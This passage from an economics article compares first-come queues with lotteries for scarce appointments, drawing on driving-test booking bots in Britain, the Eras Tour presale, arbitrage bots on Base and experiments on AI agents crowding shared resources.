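If all 400 people have equally fast agents, each has a one-in-four chance of getting an appointment. The line has become a random draw, although the clinic still describes it as first come, first served. Winners value their appointments at 50 dollars on average, so the appointments are worth 5,000 dollars in total, compared with 8,750 dollars when the 100 people who valued them most got them. But people no longer spend a total of 7,500 dollars' worth of time waiting. If the race costs nothing, net surplus is 5,000 dollars, four times the surplus when people waited in person.

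However, the draw no longer screens people by how much they value an appointment, so someone who values one at 5 dollars is as likely to get it as someone who values it at 95. Unlike a lottery the clinic runs on purpose, this draw gives people equal chances only if their agents are equally fast. The clinic can't tell whether they are, and a patient who loses every week can't find out whether she was unlucky or had a slow agent.

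The cost of the race is then subtracted from the 5,000 dollars. If each user spends 5 dollars on speed, net surplus drops to 3,000 dollars. If users spend an average of about 9.40 dollars, it falls back to 1,250 dollars. Making speed cheaper may not lower this cost, because users may race harder, as settlers did in the land rushes that *Rationing by Racing and the Oklahoma Land Rushes* describes.

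In the extreme case, people can buy as much speed as they like and whoever spends the most is always fastest. The race then works like an auction in which losers also pay their bids. The revenue equivalence result for waiting-line auctions applies here too, so the 400 people would spend about 7,500 dollars in total, the keenest 100 would win, and net surplus would be about 1,250 dollars. This matches the outcome of the original line, except that people spend money instead of time. Society loses any money that goes to servers and engineers whose only purpose is to win the race, while any that ends up as profit for the agents' providers is a transfer from patients.

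The real outcome probably lies between 1,250 and 5,000 dollars, depending on how easily people can buy speed. A better server helps little on a booking site that takes half a second to register each claim, with random delays, but any improvement in speed helps on a site that records arrivals to the millisecond.

### Claims that nobody would have made

So far the number of people who want an appointment has stayed at 400. Shahidi and colleagues argue that agents will also lead people to attempt things that weren't worth the effort before. Suppose another 400 people, who value an appointment at between 0 and 10 dollars and had never thought of asking for one, now tell their agents to try. Everyone's chance drops to one in eight. About half of the appointments go to the newcomers, who value them at an average of 5 dollars, and the total value falls from 5,000 to 2,750 dollars. The original 400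 people get 2,500 dollars of this, half of what they had before.

Shahidi and colleagues describe this kind of congestion in job applications. If an agent can write a tailored cover letter for almost nothing, each applicant has reason to send many more. Employers then have to read more applications and may find it harder to pick the right person. Each applicant is acting sensibly, but together they can make the market work worse. An application also becomes weaker evidence of interest, because the applicant no longer has to make the effort of writing it. Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making some actions costly again, for instance by charging for each post on social media.

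The evidence for this is weaker than the argument. In a draft, Shahidi and colleagues (2025) wrote that easier applications had already led to "excessive congestion in the labor market", citing a newspaper report that many firms were receiving several times more applications than in previous years. The published chapter says only that easier applications "may flood" employers. Neither version contains a model of queues or any new data, and the published one leaves the net effect on welfare as an empirical question. In *How AI Agents for Commerce Could Shape Future Markets*, an article for MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, LaMontagne says the paper presents alternative paths rather than a forecast, and notes that consumer shopping agents are still at an early stage.

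Job applications also differ from clinic appointments in that extra applications burden the employer, who has to read them. A clinic's booking site can turn away a thousand extra claims with almost no work, but other claimants lose their places to people who hardly want them.

### When agents crowd together

The random draw assumes that every appointment gets used. But a clinic might have two sites, or slots at both 9:00 and 14:00, and agents that reason alike might all choose the same site or time, leaving other appointments unused. There is some experimental evidence of this, though not from queues.

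In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups choose between two roads that slowed as traffic increased. When they added one sentence warning that others might follow a routing tip, populations of 50 agents based on GPT models crowded onto one road and left the other nearly empty. Twelve all-human groups, with 240 participants in total, stayed close to an even split. In 24 mixed groups, the imbalance grew with the share of agents, and people increasingly took the road the agents avoided. In groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's averaged 44.

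Here the agents bore most of the harm, the reverse of the clinic example, because the scarcity is of a different kind. Each additional driver on a road slows down everyone who chose it, so people benefit from going elsewhere. When claimants line up for a fixed number of places, the earliest take what they want and the others get what is left. If agents crowded onto the clinic's morning slots, an unaided claimant might still find an afternoon slot.

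Telling agents about the competition may not make them spread out. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports simulations in which groups of nine agents chose between options with limited capacity. One model, Haiku, chose the same option in every decision across 48 runs, whether or not the researchers showed it how many agents were competing. Rules improved the allocation only when they fixed every agent's choice, and some capacity went unused even then. A clinic whose patients all used similar agents could therefore leave some patients without appointments while other slots that day stayed empty.

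### One scalper takes all 100 places

So far, each agent has made one claim for one person. Suppose a scalper uses software to join the line under 100 invented names, takes all 100 appointments and offers them for resale. He charges $75 each because exactly 100 people would pay that much. At $80 he would sell only 80 appointments and earn $6,400 instead of $7,500.

The 100 buyers are the same people who would have waited in line at the clinic's door. In total, they value their appointments at 8,750 dollars and pay 7,500, so their surplus is 1,250 dollars, the same as before. The scalper now receives as revenue the 7,500 dollars that they used to lose in waiting time. If his costs are negligible, total net surplus is 8,750 dollars, more than in any of the cases above, because the people who value the appointments most get them and nobody wastes time waiting.

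The clinic offered the appointments free so that people wouldn't have to pay. This result shows that net surplus is a poor measure of whether the clinic achieved that aim, because it counts a dollar the scalper gains the same as a dollar's worth of benefit to a patient.

The buyers break even only because everyone's hour costs the same 20 dollars. In the earlier case, an hour cost half the people 16 dollars and the other half 24. When they lined up at the door, the group with cheaper time got 80 appointments and a net surplus of 1,600 dollars. When the scalper charges everyone 75 dollars, each group gets 50 appointments and a net surplus of 625 dollars. The buyers' combined surplus falls from 1,700 to 1,250 dollars, and the whole loss falls on the group with cheaper time. A patient who could spare a morning but not 75 dollars may get no appointment.

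Patients' losses also depend on how much value they kept before the scalper arrived. A guest on the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast* argued that fans got most of the value of an underpriced concert ticket before the internet, but that bots and easy resale have passed more of it to brokers. This wouldn't be true if fans had always lost the full value to waiting. In the clinic example, if a release had worked more like a random draw with little waiting, as a sale at a fixed minute can, patients would have kept 5,000 dollars, and a scalper would then cost them 3,750.

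The assumption of a single scalper also matters. If several compete to earn 7,500 dollars, they have reason to spend on faster servers, more accounts and better disguises until little profit remains. The total could then fall most of the way back to 1,250 dollars. Suen similarly shows that adding a resale market to rationing by waiting doesn't necessarily improve welfare. Bhave and Budish (2017), who studied Ticketmaster's auctions of event tickets, describe brokers' efforts to get underpriced tickets as socially wasteful.

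In *Resale and Rent-Seeking*, Leslie and Sorensen (2014) combined data on original sales and resales of rock concert tickets. They found that resale raised the efficiency of the allocation by 5 percent on average by moving tickets to people who valued them more, but that extra competition for the original tickets and the costs of trading offset a third of that gain. In an earlier draft, *The Welfare Effects of Ticket Resale* (2008), they estimated that frictionless resale would raise social welfare by 16 percent, but that resellers would take much of the surplus at the expense of concertgoers.

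These figures are far smaller than those in the clinic example, partly because buyers in the study's sample of 103 concerts resold only 4 percent of tickets on the two main resale sites. The data also come from before 2007, when some brokers had apparently automated their purchases but ordinary fans had no comparable software. The study therefore supports the argument that resale improves who gets the good while increasing the effort people put into competing for it, but it can't show how large either effect would be once agents are common.

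A company could collect the scalper's 7,500 dollars without buying any appointments. Suppose one provider's agents are always the fastest, and it sells exactly 100 subscriptions at 75 dollars a week. The 100 keenest patients subscribe and get their appointments. After paying the provider 7,500 dollars, they are left with 1,250 dollars of benefit between them. Similarly, *Gainers and Losers in Priority Services* (2023) finds that a monopolist selling faster service can leave all of its customers worse off, even though the service becomes more efficient. The clinic would find this provider harder to detect than a scalper, because every claim would come from a real patient who booked once, in her own name, and turned up.

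## What automated claimants have done to existing queues

The clinic example is invented, and real allocators seldom know which claimants used software or how much each wanted a place. But there are good records of how automation affected a few queues, and the clearest are from British driving tests, a very large American concert sale and a blockchain called Base. As far as the records show, businesses and traders in these cases used scripts they had written for one site or market. AI agents that book for ordinary people are newer, and there is much less evidence about them.

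### Competing for a driving test

The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) runs the practical driving test in England, Scotland and Wales. DVSA releases a week of appointments every Monday at 6:00, for dates 24 weeks ahead, according to its guide for learners, *Driving test appointments*. Earlier appointments can appear at any time, when somebody cancels or moves a test or DVSA adds examiners. Most test centres have no waiting list, and DVSA doesn't notify anybody when a slot comes free. A learner who wants a test within the next few months therefore has to keep checking for one.

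Much of the shortage has causes other than software. The fullest independent account is *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025), by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for the British Parliament. Pandemic restrictions prevented about 1.1 million tests. The number of people passing the theory test, which they must do before booking a practical one, rose by 43 percent between 2019–20 and 2024–25. Yet in September 2025 DVSA had only 83 more full-time examiners than in February 2021. Its reported waiting time rose from just over five weeks in February 2020 to 22 weeks in September 2025. The weekday fee has stayed at £62 since 2009, although a test now costs about £86 to provide, so no price increase held back demand.

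Two kinds of business grew out of this shortage. A cancellation checker uses software to watch the booking site, then alerts a learner to an earlier slot or tries to move her booking. Its main advantage is that it can keep checking for longer than a learner would. A reseller books tests with learners' licence numbers, sometimes without their knowledge, and sells the tests. The booking system allows one test per licence at a time, so a reseller needs many licence numbers as well as fast software. Until 2026, a buyer booked any test she could find, and the reseller swapped it for the better one he was selling.

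The National Audit Office found that instructors, driving schools and other businesses swapped 327,000 tests between learners in 2024 (17 percent of all tests), up from 39,000 in 2019. Some swaps were honest, since an instructor might give an early slot to the readiest pupil, but some learners had more than 100 swaps in their name. When DVSA asked the public about booking, 31 percent of the 21,656 people who answered said they had used a third-party reseller, and some had paid up to £500. People with a bad experience are more likely to respond, so the share among all learners may be lower.

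Traffic on the booking site also grew much faster than the number of tests. The site received about 10 million requests a day in September 2024 and about 50 million a year later, with more than 94 million on the busiest day. On 29 September 2025, 32,660 tests were available in the 24-week window, or about 1,500 daily requests for each available test. The National Audit Office treats the rise as one indicator of bot activity, but it can't be an exact count of bots because people using the site also send requests. DVSA added protective software, but developers overcame one important measure within a day.

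Some learners also adapted by booking before their first lesson, expecting to be ready 24 weeks later. Others took a slot at any centre that had one and planned to move it closer to home. In September 2025, people with a test booked in Inverness, in the north of Scotland, lived 133 kilometres away on average. The average was 89 kilometres at Launceston, in Cornwall, and 13 at West Wickham, in London. Some of these people were probably students living away from home, but the National Audit Office also sees a pattern of people booking wherever they could get a place. Each such booking takes a slot that a local learner could have used and makes it harder for DVSA to see where people want tests.

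### What the new booking rules changed

DVSA first targeted the businesses. It introduced stricter terms in January 2025 and had closed 880 business accounts by September. It also cut the number of swaps allowed per test to 30, and then to 10 in July. DVSA couldn't tell how many of the remaining accounts, about 11,600, were making money from resale, or measure what the closures had achieved.

The government then changed the rules for everyone, in stages set out in its guidance, *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026*. From 31 March, a learner could change a booking twice instead of six times. From 12 May, only the learner could book or manage a test, and she could no longer use an unofficial service to search for one. From 9 June, she could move a test only to one of the three nearest centres or back to the centre she had first booked. DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving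 test booking services* (2026) adds that booking a test for somebody else is now illegal.

A learner who has used both changes can reset the limit by cancelling and booking again, according to DVSA's *Changes to the driving test booking rules* (2026), but she gives up her slot. The limits on swaps and moves make it harder to stockpile tests and sell them to people elsewhere. The ban on search services also affects businesses that never held a test and only watched for cancellations.

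DVSA's *Listening, learning, changing* (2026), an update for driving instructors, gives figures from before and after most of these changes:

| Measure | End of March 2026 | End of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DVSA's usual waiting-time measure | 22.1 weeks | 20.7 weeks |
| Centres showing a 24-week wait | 182 | 143 |
| Share of appointments still free | 7.7% | 11.8% |
| Median time from booking to test | 9.0 weeks | 11.1 weeks |

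The two measures of waiting moved in opposite directions because the usual one is the number of weeks until at least 10 percent of a week's appointments are still free, while the other is the median time between booking and test for people tested that month. DVSA's *Giving you a clearer picture of driving test waiting times* (2026) illustrates the difference with a centre that offers 200 tests a week. If 5 percent of them are free, that week falls below the usual measure's threshold, but ten learners could still get a test in it.

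People who keep checking find such slots. In May 2026 the usual measure was 21.8 weeks nationally, while the median was 9.7. At Darlington, in northern England, the figures were 13 and 6.7 weeks. But at Pinner, in London, they were 24 and 23, so repeated checking apparently gained learners very little there.

DVSA had expected the median to rise once it closed the unofficial ways of finding earlier tests. If its explanation is right, the search services had been getting many of their customers earlier dates, some of which would otherwise have gone to learners who searched for themselves. The published figures don't separate the two groups, so they can't show how much the learners who searched for themselves gained from the ban. The ban may also leave more slots unused, because a program may fill a slot cancelled at short notice that nobody else would have taken. Learners cancelled 84,901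 tests through the booking system in 2024–25, and DVSA doesn't know how many of those slots somebody else took.

The improvement in availability is also hard to attribute to the booking rules. DVSA carried out 197,295 tests in July 2026, a monthly record and about 15 percent more than a year earlier, after recruiting examiners and paying for overtime. It acknowledges that the rules are not the only cause. They took effect at every centre in Great Britain on the same dates, so there is no comparison group. Availability kept improving in the autumn. *Driving test wait times finally dip below 20 weeks* (Jervis, 2026) reports about 2.16 million tests over the past year, and the median wait for October was 10.3 weeks.

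Under the new rules, learners who could once pay a service to watch for earlier tests must now mostly do it themselves. DVSA advises them to keep checking, but warns that anyone who searches too often may be locked out for a while. Many people wrongly believed that DVSA released all appointments on Monday at 6:00, so they joined the online queue then even if they wanted an earlier test. This did not help them find one, and it made the queue longer for everyone else. DVSA published its guide in August 2026 partly to correct this mistake. It is also building a new booking platform, but DVSA's *New driving test booking service* (2026) states that the platform will not create more tests.

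### A concert sale that bots slowed down

In large concert sales, the same contest takes place within a few hours. In November 2022 Ticketmaster, the largest American ticket seller, held a presale for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour. About 3.5 million fans had registered, and the company sent 1.5 million of them access codes for an online queue. Ticketmaster said afterwards that its systems had received 3.5 billion requests, four times their previous peak. It sold more than 2 million tickets that day, which works out to up to 1,750 requests per ticket.

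Joe Berchtold, the president of Ticketmaster's parent company, Live Nation, testified about the sale to the US Senate Judiciary Committee in January 2023. He said bot traffic had been three times higher than the company had ever experienced, and that bots had attacked the servers that checked the access codes. According to his testimony, the bots got no tickets, but Ticketmaster had to slow and even pause its sales. It then cancelled the sale to the general public, citing heavy demand on its systems and too few remaining tickets.

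Berchtold was also defending his company. Senators wanted to know whether Ticketmaster had prepared badly because it had so little competition, and a bot attack was a convenient explanation. The 3.5 billion requests include those of real fans, many of whom reloaded the page when it stalled. His testimony is therefore better evidence that the site was overloaded than that bots caused most of the load.

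If his account is accurate, though, bots can harm other claimants without winning anything. When a site is near its capacity, which the clinic's was not, processing the bots' failed attempts makes people with valid claims wait longer.

### Why nearly free attempts become a flood

Blockchains allow a much closer look at failed attempts because they record failures as well as successes. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep and anyone can read. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) examines nine months of trading on Base, a blockchain with fast transactions and very low fees.

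The scarce good here is a price difference. If a token costs slightly less on one exchange than on another, a bot can profit by buying it on the first and selling it on the second, which traders call arbitrage. The first valid trade uses up the opportunity. Traders can pay a priority fee to have a transaction processed sooner, so the allocation is not purely first come, first served.

Wu and Öz distinguish two main ways that bots compete. A targeted bot finds a profitable trade, then submits a transaction for it. A probing bot sends transactions without knowing whether there is a profit to be made. Each transaction checks current prices while Base is processing it, trades if it finds a profit and otherwise stops.

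Probing makes sense whenever

*p* · *V* ≥ *c*

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *V* is what a success is worth and *c* is the cost of an attempt. Suppose that a success is worth one dollar and an attempt costs a tenth of a cent. A trader then breaks even with one success in 1,000 attempts, so 999 failures are an ordinary business expense. If the cost falls to a hundredth of a cent, she can afford 9,999. She doesn't need to be careless or malicious to flood the system, because each attempt is worth making on its own.

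Competition adds to the flood. In Wu and Öz's model, new bots enter until none of them can expect a profit. When both kinds of bot are active, this happens at

*m* = *η* · *λ* · *V* / *K*

Here *m* is roughly the number of competing bots, *λ* is the number of opportunities a probing bot can reach in a given period, and *K* is its total cost over that period. The factor *η* is the chance that its transaction, which takes more processing than a targeted one, is still in time to compete. All else equal, halving the cost of taking part doubles the number of bots. Cheaper attempts therefore don't leave traders richer for long, because more of them share the same opportunities, which is another case of rent dissipation, through spending on computing rather than hours in line.

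Wu and Öz found 21.4 million successful trades of this kind between June 2025 and February 2026, and 986 million failed attempts by the same bots. They sorted the bots by examining a sample of their successful trades. A third group checked prices only along the route it went on to use, which could fit either strategy:

| Type of bot | Successful trades | Failed attempts | Failures per success |
|---|---|---|---|
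| Targeted | 7.67 million | 23.63 million | 3 |
| Checks one route | 8.83 million | 27.63 million | 3 |
| Probing | 4.87 million | 934.30 million | 192 |

Probing bots made 23 percent of the successful trades but 95 percent of the failed attempts. They used 20 percent of Base's processing capacity, nearly all of it on failures, which left less for other users. Successful trades by all the bots together used only 1.3 percent.

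Base adds a block of transactions every two seconds, and its first change, in July 2025, was to divide each block into slices of a fifth of a second. Probing transactions are bulky and often don't fit into the earliest slice, so targeted bots gained an advantage. Wu and Öz counted 782 probing bots in the four weeks before the change and 157 in the four weeks after it. Part of this decline began earlier, when a boom in certain tokens ended.

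The number of failed attempts by probing bots still rose slightly, from 68.4 to 70.5 million. The finer clock had changed which bots could win without making it more expensive to lose, so the bots that remained, along with some new ones, each made more than four times as many attempts per week.

### Raising the price of failure

In December 2025 Base introduced a minimum fee for each unit of processing work, and by February 2026 it had raised the minimum in steps to 25 times its original level. A failed attempt by a typical probing bot uses about 277,000 units, which at the final level cost at least 0.0000014 ether, the currency in which Base charges fees. That minimum is less than one US cent unless an ether costs more than about 7,200 dollars. But a probing bot pays for some 190 failures per success and a targeted bot for about three, so the fee adds far more to a probing bot's cost per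 success.

The share of active bots that probed fell from 22.0 to 8.4 percent. In Wu and Öz's comparison of the last week of November with the last week of February, the number of probing bots fell only from 42 to 35, so most of the drop in share must have come from growth in the number of other bots. That fits the prediction that a fee shifts the balance towards targeted trading, but the effect on probing is smaller than the percentages suggest.

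Among bots that made many attempts, the fee was more likely to drive out those that made small gains, while those that found valuable trades could afford to keep failing. The surviving bots traded 87 cents' worth per attempt after the first fee step, up from 36 cents, and $1.31 after the last, up from 46 cents. The figure fell after the second step, which came in late December, when trading slumped across the market.

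Failed attempts also took up a smaller share of Base's capacity over these months. Wu and Öz are cautious about this result because December and early January were quiet, and a burst of new opportunities in late January temporarily brought the probing bots back. Their data also cover only one full week after the last increase. The study suggests that even a very small charge for failing discourages the least productive attempts, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how many.

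The same arithmetic would apply to a booking site that charged for each request. At a tenth of a penny per request, a learner who sent 1,000 requests over several months would pay £1. The senders of the 50 million daily requests to the driving-test site would together pay £50,000 a day. A reseller who earns hundreds of pounds on a test could still afford a great many requests, as the most profitable bots on Base could.

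### AI agents are still rare

None of these floods needed an AI agent, and consumer agents have hardly begun to buy things. One of the few counts of their purchases comes from Uber, which handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. AI agents placed 500 of the food orders and booked four of the rides, or about one purchase in 635,000.

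Uber can count only the agents it recognises. Ordering a ride in its app also takes seconds, so people have little reason to hand the task to an agent. They might be keener to use one for an appointment that takes weeks of checking to get, but nobody has published a comparable count for such appointments.

Companies that sell bot protection describe much more agent activity. In LBC's *Bots are destroying one of Britain’s last great institutions*, Benjamin Barrier, a co-founder of the bot-detection company DataDome, writes that requests from AI agents on its network rose by 45 percent in the second quarter of 2026, to more than 17 billion. DataDome has a commercial interest in a high figure, and Barrier doesn't explain how the company distinguishes agents from other software. Even if the figure is right, it doesn't conflict with Uber's. An agent can open dozens of pages to compare prices without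 booking anything, so the number of requests is a poor measure of how many places agents take.

Surveys suggest that people like to search with AI but hesitate to let it book tickets. Afar, a travel magazine, cites a 2026 survey of more than 100,000 air passengers in which nearly half had used AI to plan trips and search for flights. In another survey, only 2 percent of leisure travellers were willing to let an autonomous agent book a ticket. One industry analyst told the magazine that he expects booking flights through agents to become commonplace within three years.

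### Patient rather than quick

The magazine's writer also tested agents in November 2026 by asking for a nonstop flight from Washington to Cancún. Google's Gemini agent spent 21 minutes clicking through dozens of pages to find a fare of 767 dollars. It then stopped to ask for the traveller's details, and again for permission to go ahead. Google's ordinary AI search found a fare 138 dollars lower in less than ten seconds, but left the booking to the user. Meta's Muse agent found the same lower fare in three minutes and offered to book it.

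One writer's attempt at one route can't establish how fast agents are in general, and searching for the best fare takes more steps than claiming a known slot. The sevenfold difference between Gemini and Muse also shows that speed depends heavily on the product. Some companies are connecting agents directly to airlines' systems so that they don't have to click through pages designed for people, and an agent that can write code might produce a fast script for its user. Consumer agents may therefore get faster, but for now even three minutes is far too slow to compete with scripts that finish in a fraction of a second.

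An agent's slowness matters much less when nobody knows when a place will appear. Some travel tools already monitor a booked route continuously and alert the traveller when the fare drops, and the same kind of monitoring would work for cancelled appointments. If a cancelled clinic appointment stays on the page for ten minutes at two in the morning, an agent that needs three minutes to book it can do so while other patients are asleep. When appointments are released at a known time, such as 9:00 on Monday, the same agent may still be opening the calendar when the last one is taken.

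## Replacing the queue with a lottery

A lottery chooses among eligible claimants at random, so it gives no advantage to someone who claims the night before or clicks a tenth of a second sooner. Lotteries already allocate some scarce goods. *Lottery Rather than Waiting-Line Auction* (Koh, Yang and Zhu, 2006) mentions hunting permits, fishing berths and university places. *Born to wait?* (Huang, Liu and Zhang, 2023, University of Nottingham discussion paper) adds cheap Broadway tickets and vehicle licences in large Chinese cities.

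Suppose the clinic takes names until Sunday evening and then draws 100 of the 400. Net surplus is 5,000 dollars, the same as when everyone had an equally fast agent and the race cost nothing. It was 1,250 dollars when people queued at the door. Compared with the queue, the draw loses 3,750 dollars of value because many winners don't want an appointment very much, but it saves 7,500 dollars' worth of time.

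In this example, nobody does worse on average under the lottery than in the old line. The patient who most wants an appointment values it at 100 dollars. In the line she gained 25 dollars after subtracting the value of her time spent waiting, and a one-in-four chance of a free appointment is also worth 25 dollars to her. Everyone else gains more from the lottery than from the line. Patients without agents gain an average of 12.50 dollars from the lottery, compared with 3.13 dollars from the line when nobody had an agent and 0.69 dollars when 60 people did.

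### When the queue does better

Now suppose that 40 of the 400 people value an appointment at 1,000 dollars, perhaps because they are in severe pain, and the other 360 value it at 10 dollars. A half-hour wait, which costs each person 10 dollars, is enough to ration the places. The 40 come slightly earlier to secure a place, and 60 of the others take the rest. The appointments are worth 40,600 dollars to the people who get them and the waiting costs 1,000, so the net surplus is 39,600 dollars. In a lottery, the average winner values an appointment at 109 dollars, so the total is 10,900 dollars, and about 30 of the 40 people who value an appointment most don't get one.

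Winners in a queue keep only the difference between their own value for a place and the highest value among those who miss out, because that value sets the cost of the wait. In a lottery, each place yields the average value of everyone who entered. A queue therefore does better only if what its winners keep exceeds the entrants' average value. In the original clinic example, the winners keep 12.50 dollars and the average value is 50, so the lottery does better. In the second example, they keep 396 dollars and the average value is 109, so the queue does better.

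The table shows the same comparison for several distributions of values, always with 400 people and 100 appointments. In the exponential case, low values are the most common, and the number of people who value an appointment above a given amount halves each time that amount rises by 35 dollars.

| Spread of values | Net surplus, queue | Net surplus, lottery |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped around $50, with three-quarters between $40 and $60 | about $575 | $5,000 |
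| Even from $0 to $100 | $1,250 | $5,000 |
| From $0 to $100, but half below $25 | about $2,100 | about $3,300 |
| Exponential, with an average of $50 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 40 people at $1,000 and 360 at $10 | $39,600 | $10,900 |

Taylor, Tsui and Zhu (2003), in *Lottery or waiting-line auction?*, found that a lottery generally does better compared with a queue when people differ less in how long they are willing to wait. In their simulations, the lottery was more efficient in most circumstances.

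Koh and colleagues then derived exact formulas for several families of distributions, on the assumption that everyone's time costs the same. When values are spread evenly, a queue for *m* places among *n* people yields a fraction

(*m* + 1) / (*n* + 1)

of the lottery's surplus, which is about a quarter for the clinic. The lottery always wins in this case, though by less as places become more plentiful. With bell-shaped values it almost always wins, however many places there are. In a family of distributions that includes the exponential, the queue wins whenever the tail of high values is longer than the exponential's, and the lottery wins whenever it is shorter.

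The number of appointments can also determine whether the queue or the lottery does better. In the third row of the table, the lottery does better with 100 appointments, but with 300 the queue yields 11,250 dollars and the lottery 10,000. This is because with 300 appointments, a wait equivalent to about 6 dollars is enough to keep out the 100 people who want one least, while with 100 appointments the wait has to be equivalent to about 56 dollars.

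Koh and colleagues write in the introduction to their article that a queue can do better than a lottery when places are very scarce, but their propositions imply the opposite. *The General Dominance of Lottery over Waiting-Line Auction* (Koh, Yang and Zhu, 2002), an earlier version of the article, states the same condition as the propositions.

All these comparisons assume that people wait in person. Suppose agents are equally common among the 40 keen people and the 360 others, and that people can join the line at any time over the weekend. If 60 people have agents, they take 60 places, 54 of which go to people who value them at 10 dollars. That leaves 40 places, enough for the 34 keen people without agents, who still need to wait only about half an hour. Net surplus is 40,200 dollars, slightly more than before.

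If 70 people have agents, however, only 30 places remain for 33 keen people. Each would give up as much as 50 hours, worth 1,000 dollars, so they start waiting at 7:00 on Saturday and the wait uses up everything they could gain. Net surplus falls to 7,630 dollars, less than the lottery's 10,900. Real values differ more gradually, so the decline would be less sudden, but a queue that sorts people well can still lose its advantage over the lottery long before everyone has an agent.

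### Urgent cases and bad luck

Few clinics would accept a lottery that turns away most of the people in severe pain, but a clinic can usually learn something about urgency by asking, and can give the more urgent patients priority. Suppose a nurse's questions identify 30 of the 40 keen people. If the clinic books those 30 first and draws the other 70 places from everyone else, net surplus is about 32,600 dollars. Even though the questions miss 10 keen people, the clinic recovers most of the surplus lost under the lottery, without making anybody wait.

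Separate draws can also favour poorer claimants without making them queue. Koh and colleagues suggest dividing claimants by income, holding a lottery within each group and reserving relatively more places for the poorer group.

Repeated draws can also leave some patients losing for weeks. If the clinic holds the same lottery every Monday, a patient who enters each week wins after four weeks on average, but about one patient in 18 loses the first ten draws. The clinic could give people a better chance after several losses. Like a waiting list, this would give some priority to people who have waited longer, but they still would not have to spend time in line.

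### When appointments differ

So far the clinic's appointments have all been alike. In *No Screening is More Efficient with Multiple Objects* (2024, revised September 2026), Noda and Okada study goods that differ, such as appointments at different times and places. They find that variety usually weakens the case for making people compete, although in principle it could strengthen it, because competition can also help people get the appointment that suits them best.

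When people can choose, the relevant measure is how much each person values her favourite option. Someone who has no use for a morning appointment may badly want an afternoon one. With more options, fewer people are indifferent to all of them, so there is less to gain from identifying the people who want one most.

In the exponential case in the table, the queue and the lottery tie at 5,000 dollars. Suppose instead that half the appointments are in the morning and half in the afternoon, and people's values for the two are unrelated. The clinic draws names at random, and each winner in turn chooses from what is left, a method economists call serial dictatorship. People value their favourite at 75 dollars on average, so the lottery yields about 7,500 dollars. The queue yields only about 5,200, because people also wait longer for an appointment they value more.

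Noda and Okada give an exact condition for when an allocator should not make people compete. In a large market, a random order is best if, for every cutoff *t*,

E[*v*] ≥ E[*v* − *t* | *v* > *t*]

where *v* is the value of a person's favourite option. The left side is the average value across everyone. The right side is what people with values above *t* keep, on average, if they have to give up *t* to get a place. This is the comparison behind the table, applied to every possible length of wait. Noda and Okada prove that if the condition holds for some number of options, it still holds when the allocator adds another.

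Their proof assumes that people's values for different kinds of place are independent and that there are equally many places of each kind. They also simulated small markets with twice as many people as places, where every place was of a different kind. They chose a distribution of values for which full competition is best when there is only one kind. Random order did better than full competition once there were three kinds, and with six or more it did almost as well as the best mechanism their machine-learning method found.

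Variety helps less if a person who values one slot highly also values the others highly, as when a patient in pain would take any appointment. If instead everybody prefers the same Saturday slots, a race becomes more wasteful, because people spend time competing for something they all value about equally. Some competition can still be worthwhile when a few people value a place extremely highly. In one of Noda and Okada's examples, where there are places for half the population, the best policy guarantees a place to anyone who makes a large sacrifice. Only the keenest 1.5 percent do so, and everyone else enters a lottery for the remaining places.

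### Booking vaccines by invitation

Noda and Okada apply their results to Covid-19 vaccination. The doses were much alike, but the appointments differed in date, time and location, and sometimes in the type of vaccine. Many authorities released appointments to everyone eligible at the same moment. People could choose the slot they preferred, but those who responded fastest chose first, and the rush often caused congestion and confusion.

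Noda and Okada propose a system they call register-invite-book. People register, and the authority orders them by its existing eligibility and priority rules, breaking ties at random or by another method unrelated to effort. It then invites them in small batches to choose from the remaining slots and confirms each booking immediately. The priority rules account for urgency, so chance decides only between people the authority would otherwise treat alike.

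An agent could still answer an invitation faster than a person, but its user would be competing only with the few others invited in the same batch. If the authority never invites more people than it has slots, speed affects only which slot the user gets.

Individual draws also split up people who want to go together. Suppose a mother and her child both need an appointment and each has a one-in-four chance. Both win in about 1 draw out of 16, and only one of them wins in about 6 out of 16. The clinic can avoid this by letting them share a single ticket with a one-in-four chance of winning two appointments.

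The clinic must ensure that each group holds only one ticket. If four friends could each enter for all four, and every ticket had a one-in-four chance, the group would succeed 68 percent of the time. The clinic also needs a rule for when it draws a pair and has only one place left. It could give that place to the next person who entered alone, which slightly favours single entrants, or keep a place in reserve.

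### Not knowing whose time is costly

*Prices vs. Quantities* finds that a random draw is the best protection against the worst case when an allocator doesn't know how people's willingness to wait relates to their waiting costs.

A queue does worst when the people least willing to wait are those whose time is most expensive. For example, a man and a woman might both want the same place. He would wait up to four hours at a cost of $5 an hour, so he values the place at $20. She would wait only two hours, but at $35 an hour, so she values it at $70. In a queue, he gets the place by waiting the two hours it takes to deter her. This costs him $10 and leaves a net surplus of $10, while a coin toss would yield $45 on average.

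Agents make something close to this case quite likely, because the clinic can't tell whether a very early claim reflects strong interest or just the use of software.

The theorem gives an allocator limited guidance, because the surplus a random draw guarantees depends on the person least willing to wait. If that person wouldn't wait at all, as in the clinic example, a random draw guarantees nothing, so the worst case gives no reason to prefer it to a queue. The earlier comparisons based on likely values are more useful to an allocator that has some idea of what people want.

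### A laboratory comparison

Huang and colleagues tested queues and lotteries with 344 students at Nanjing Audit University. In the main comparison, some groups had five people and three booking slots, and others had seven people and two slots. Each person privately learned what a slot was worth to her, between 400 and 600 units of experimental money. She could also earn 35 units each time she correctly counted the dots in a picture, but not while the booking page was on her screen.

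Each round had two four-minute stages. In the queue groups, people kept their place in the first stage only while they stayed on the booking page, and those at the front when the stage ended got the slots. In the lottery groups, people pressed a button once and could return to work. In the second stage, one slot became free at a random moment, as if somebody had cancelled. People in the queue groups had to look for it and book it before anyone else, while those in the lottery groups could enter another draw.

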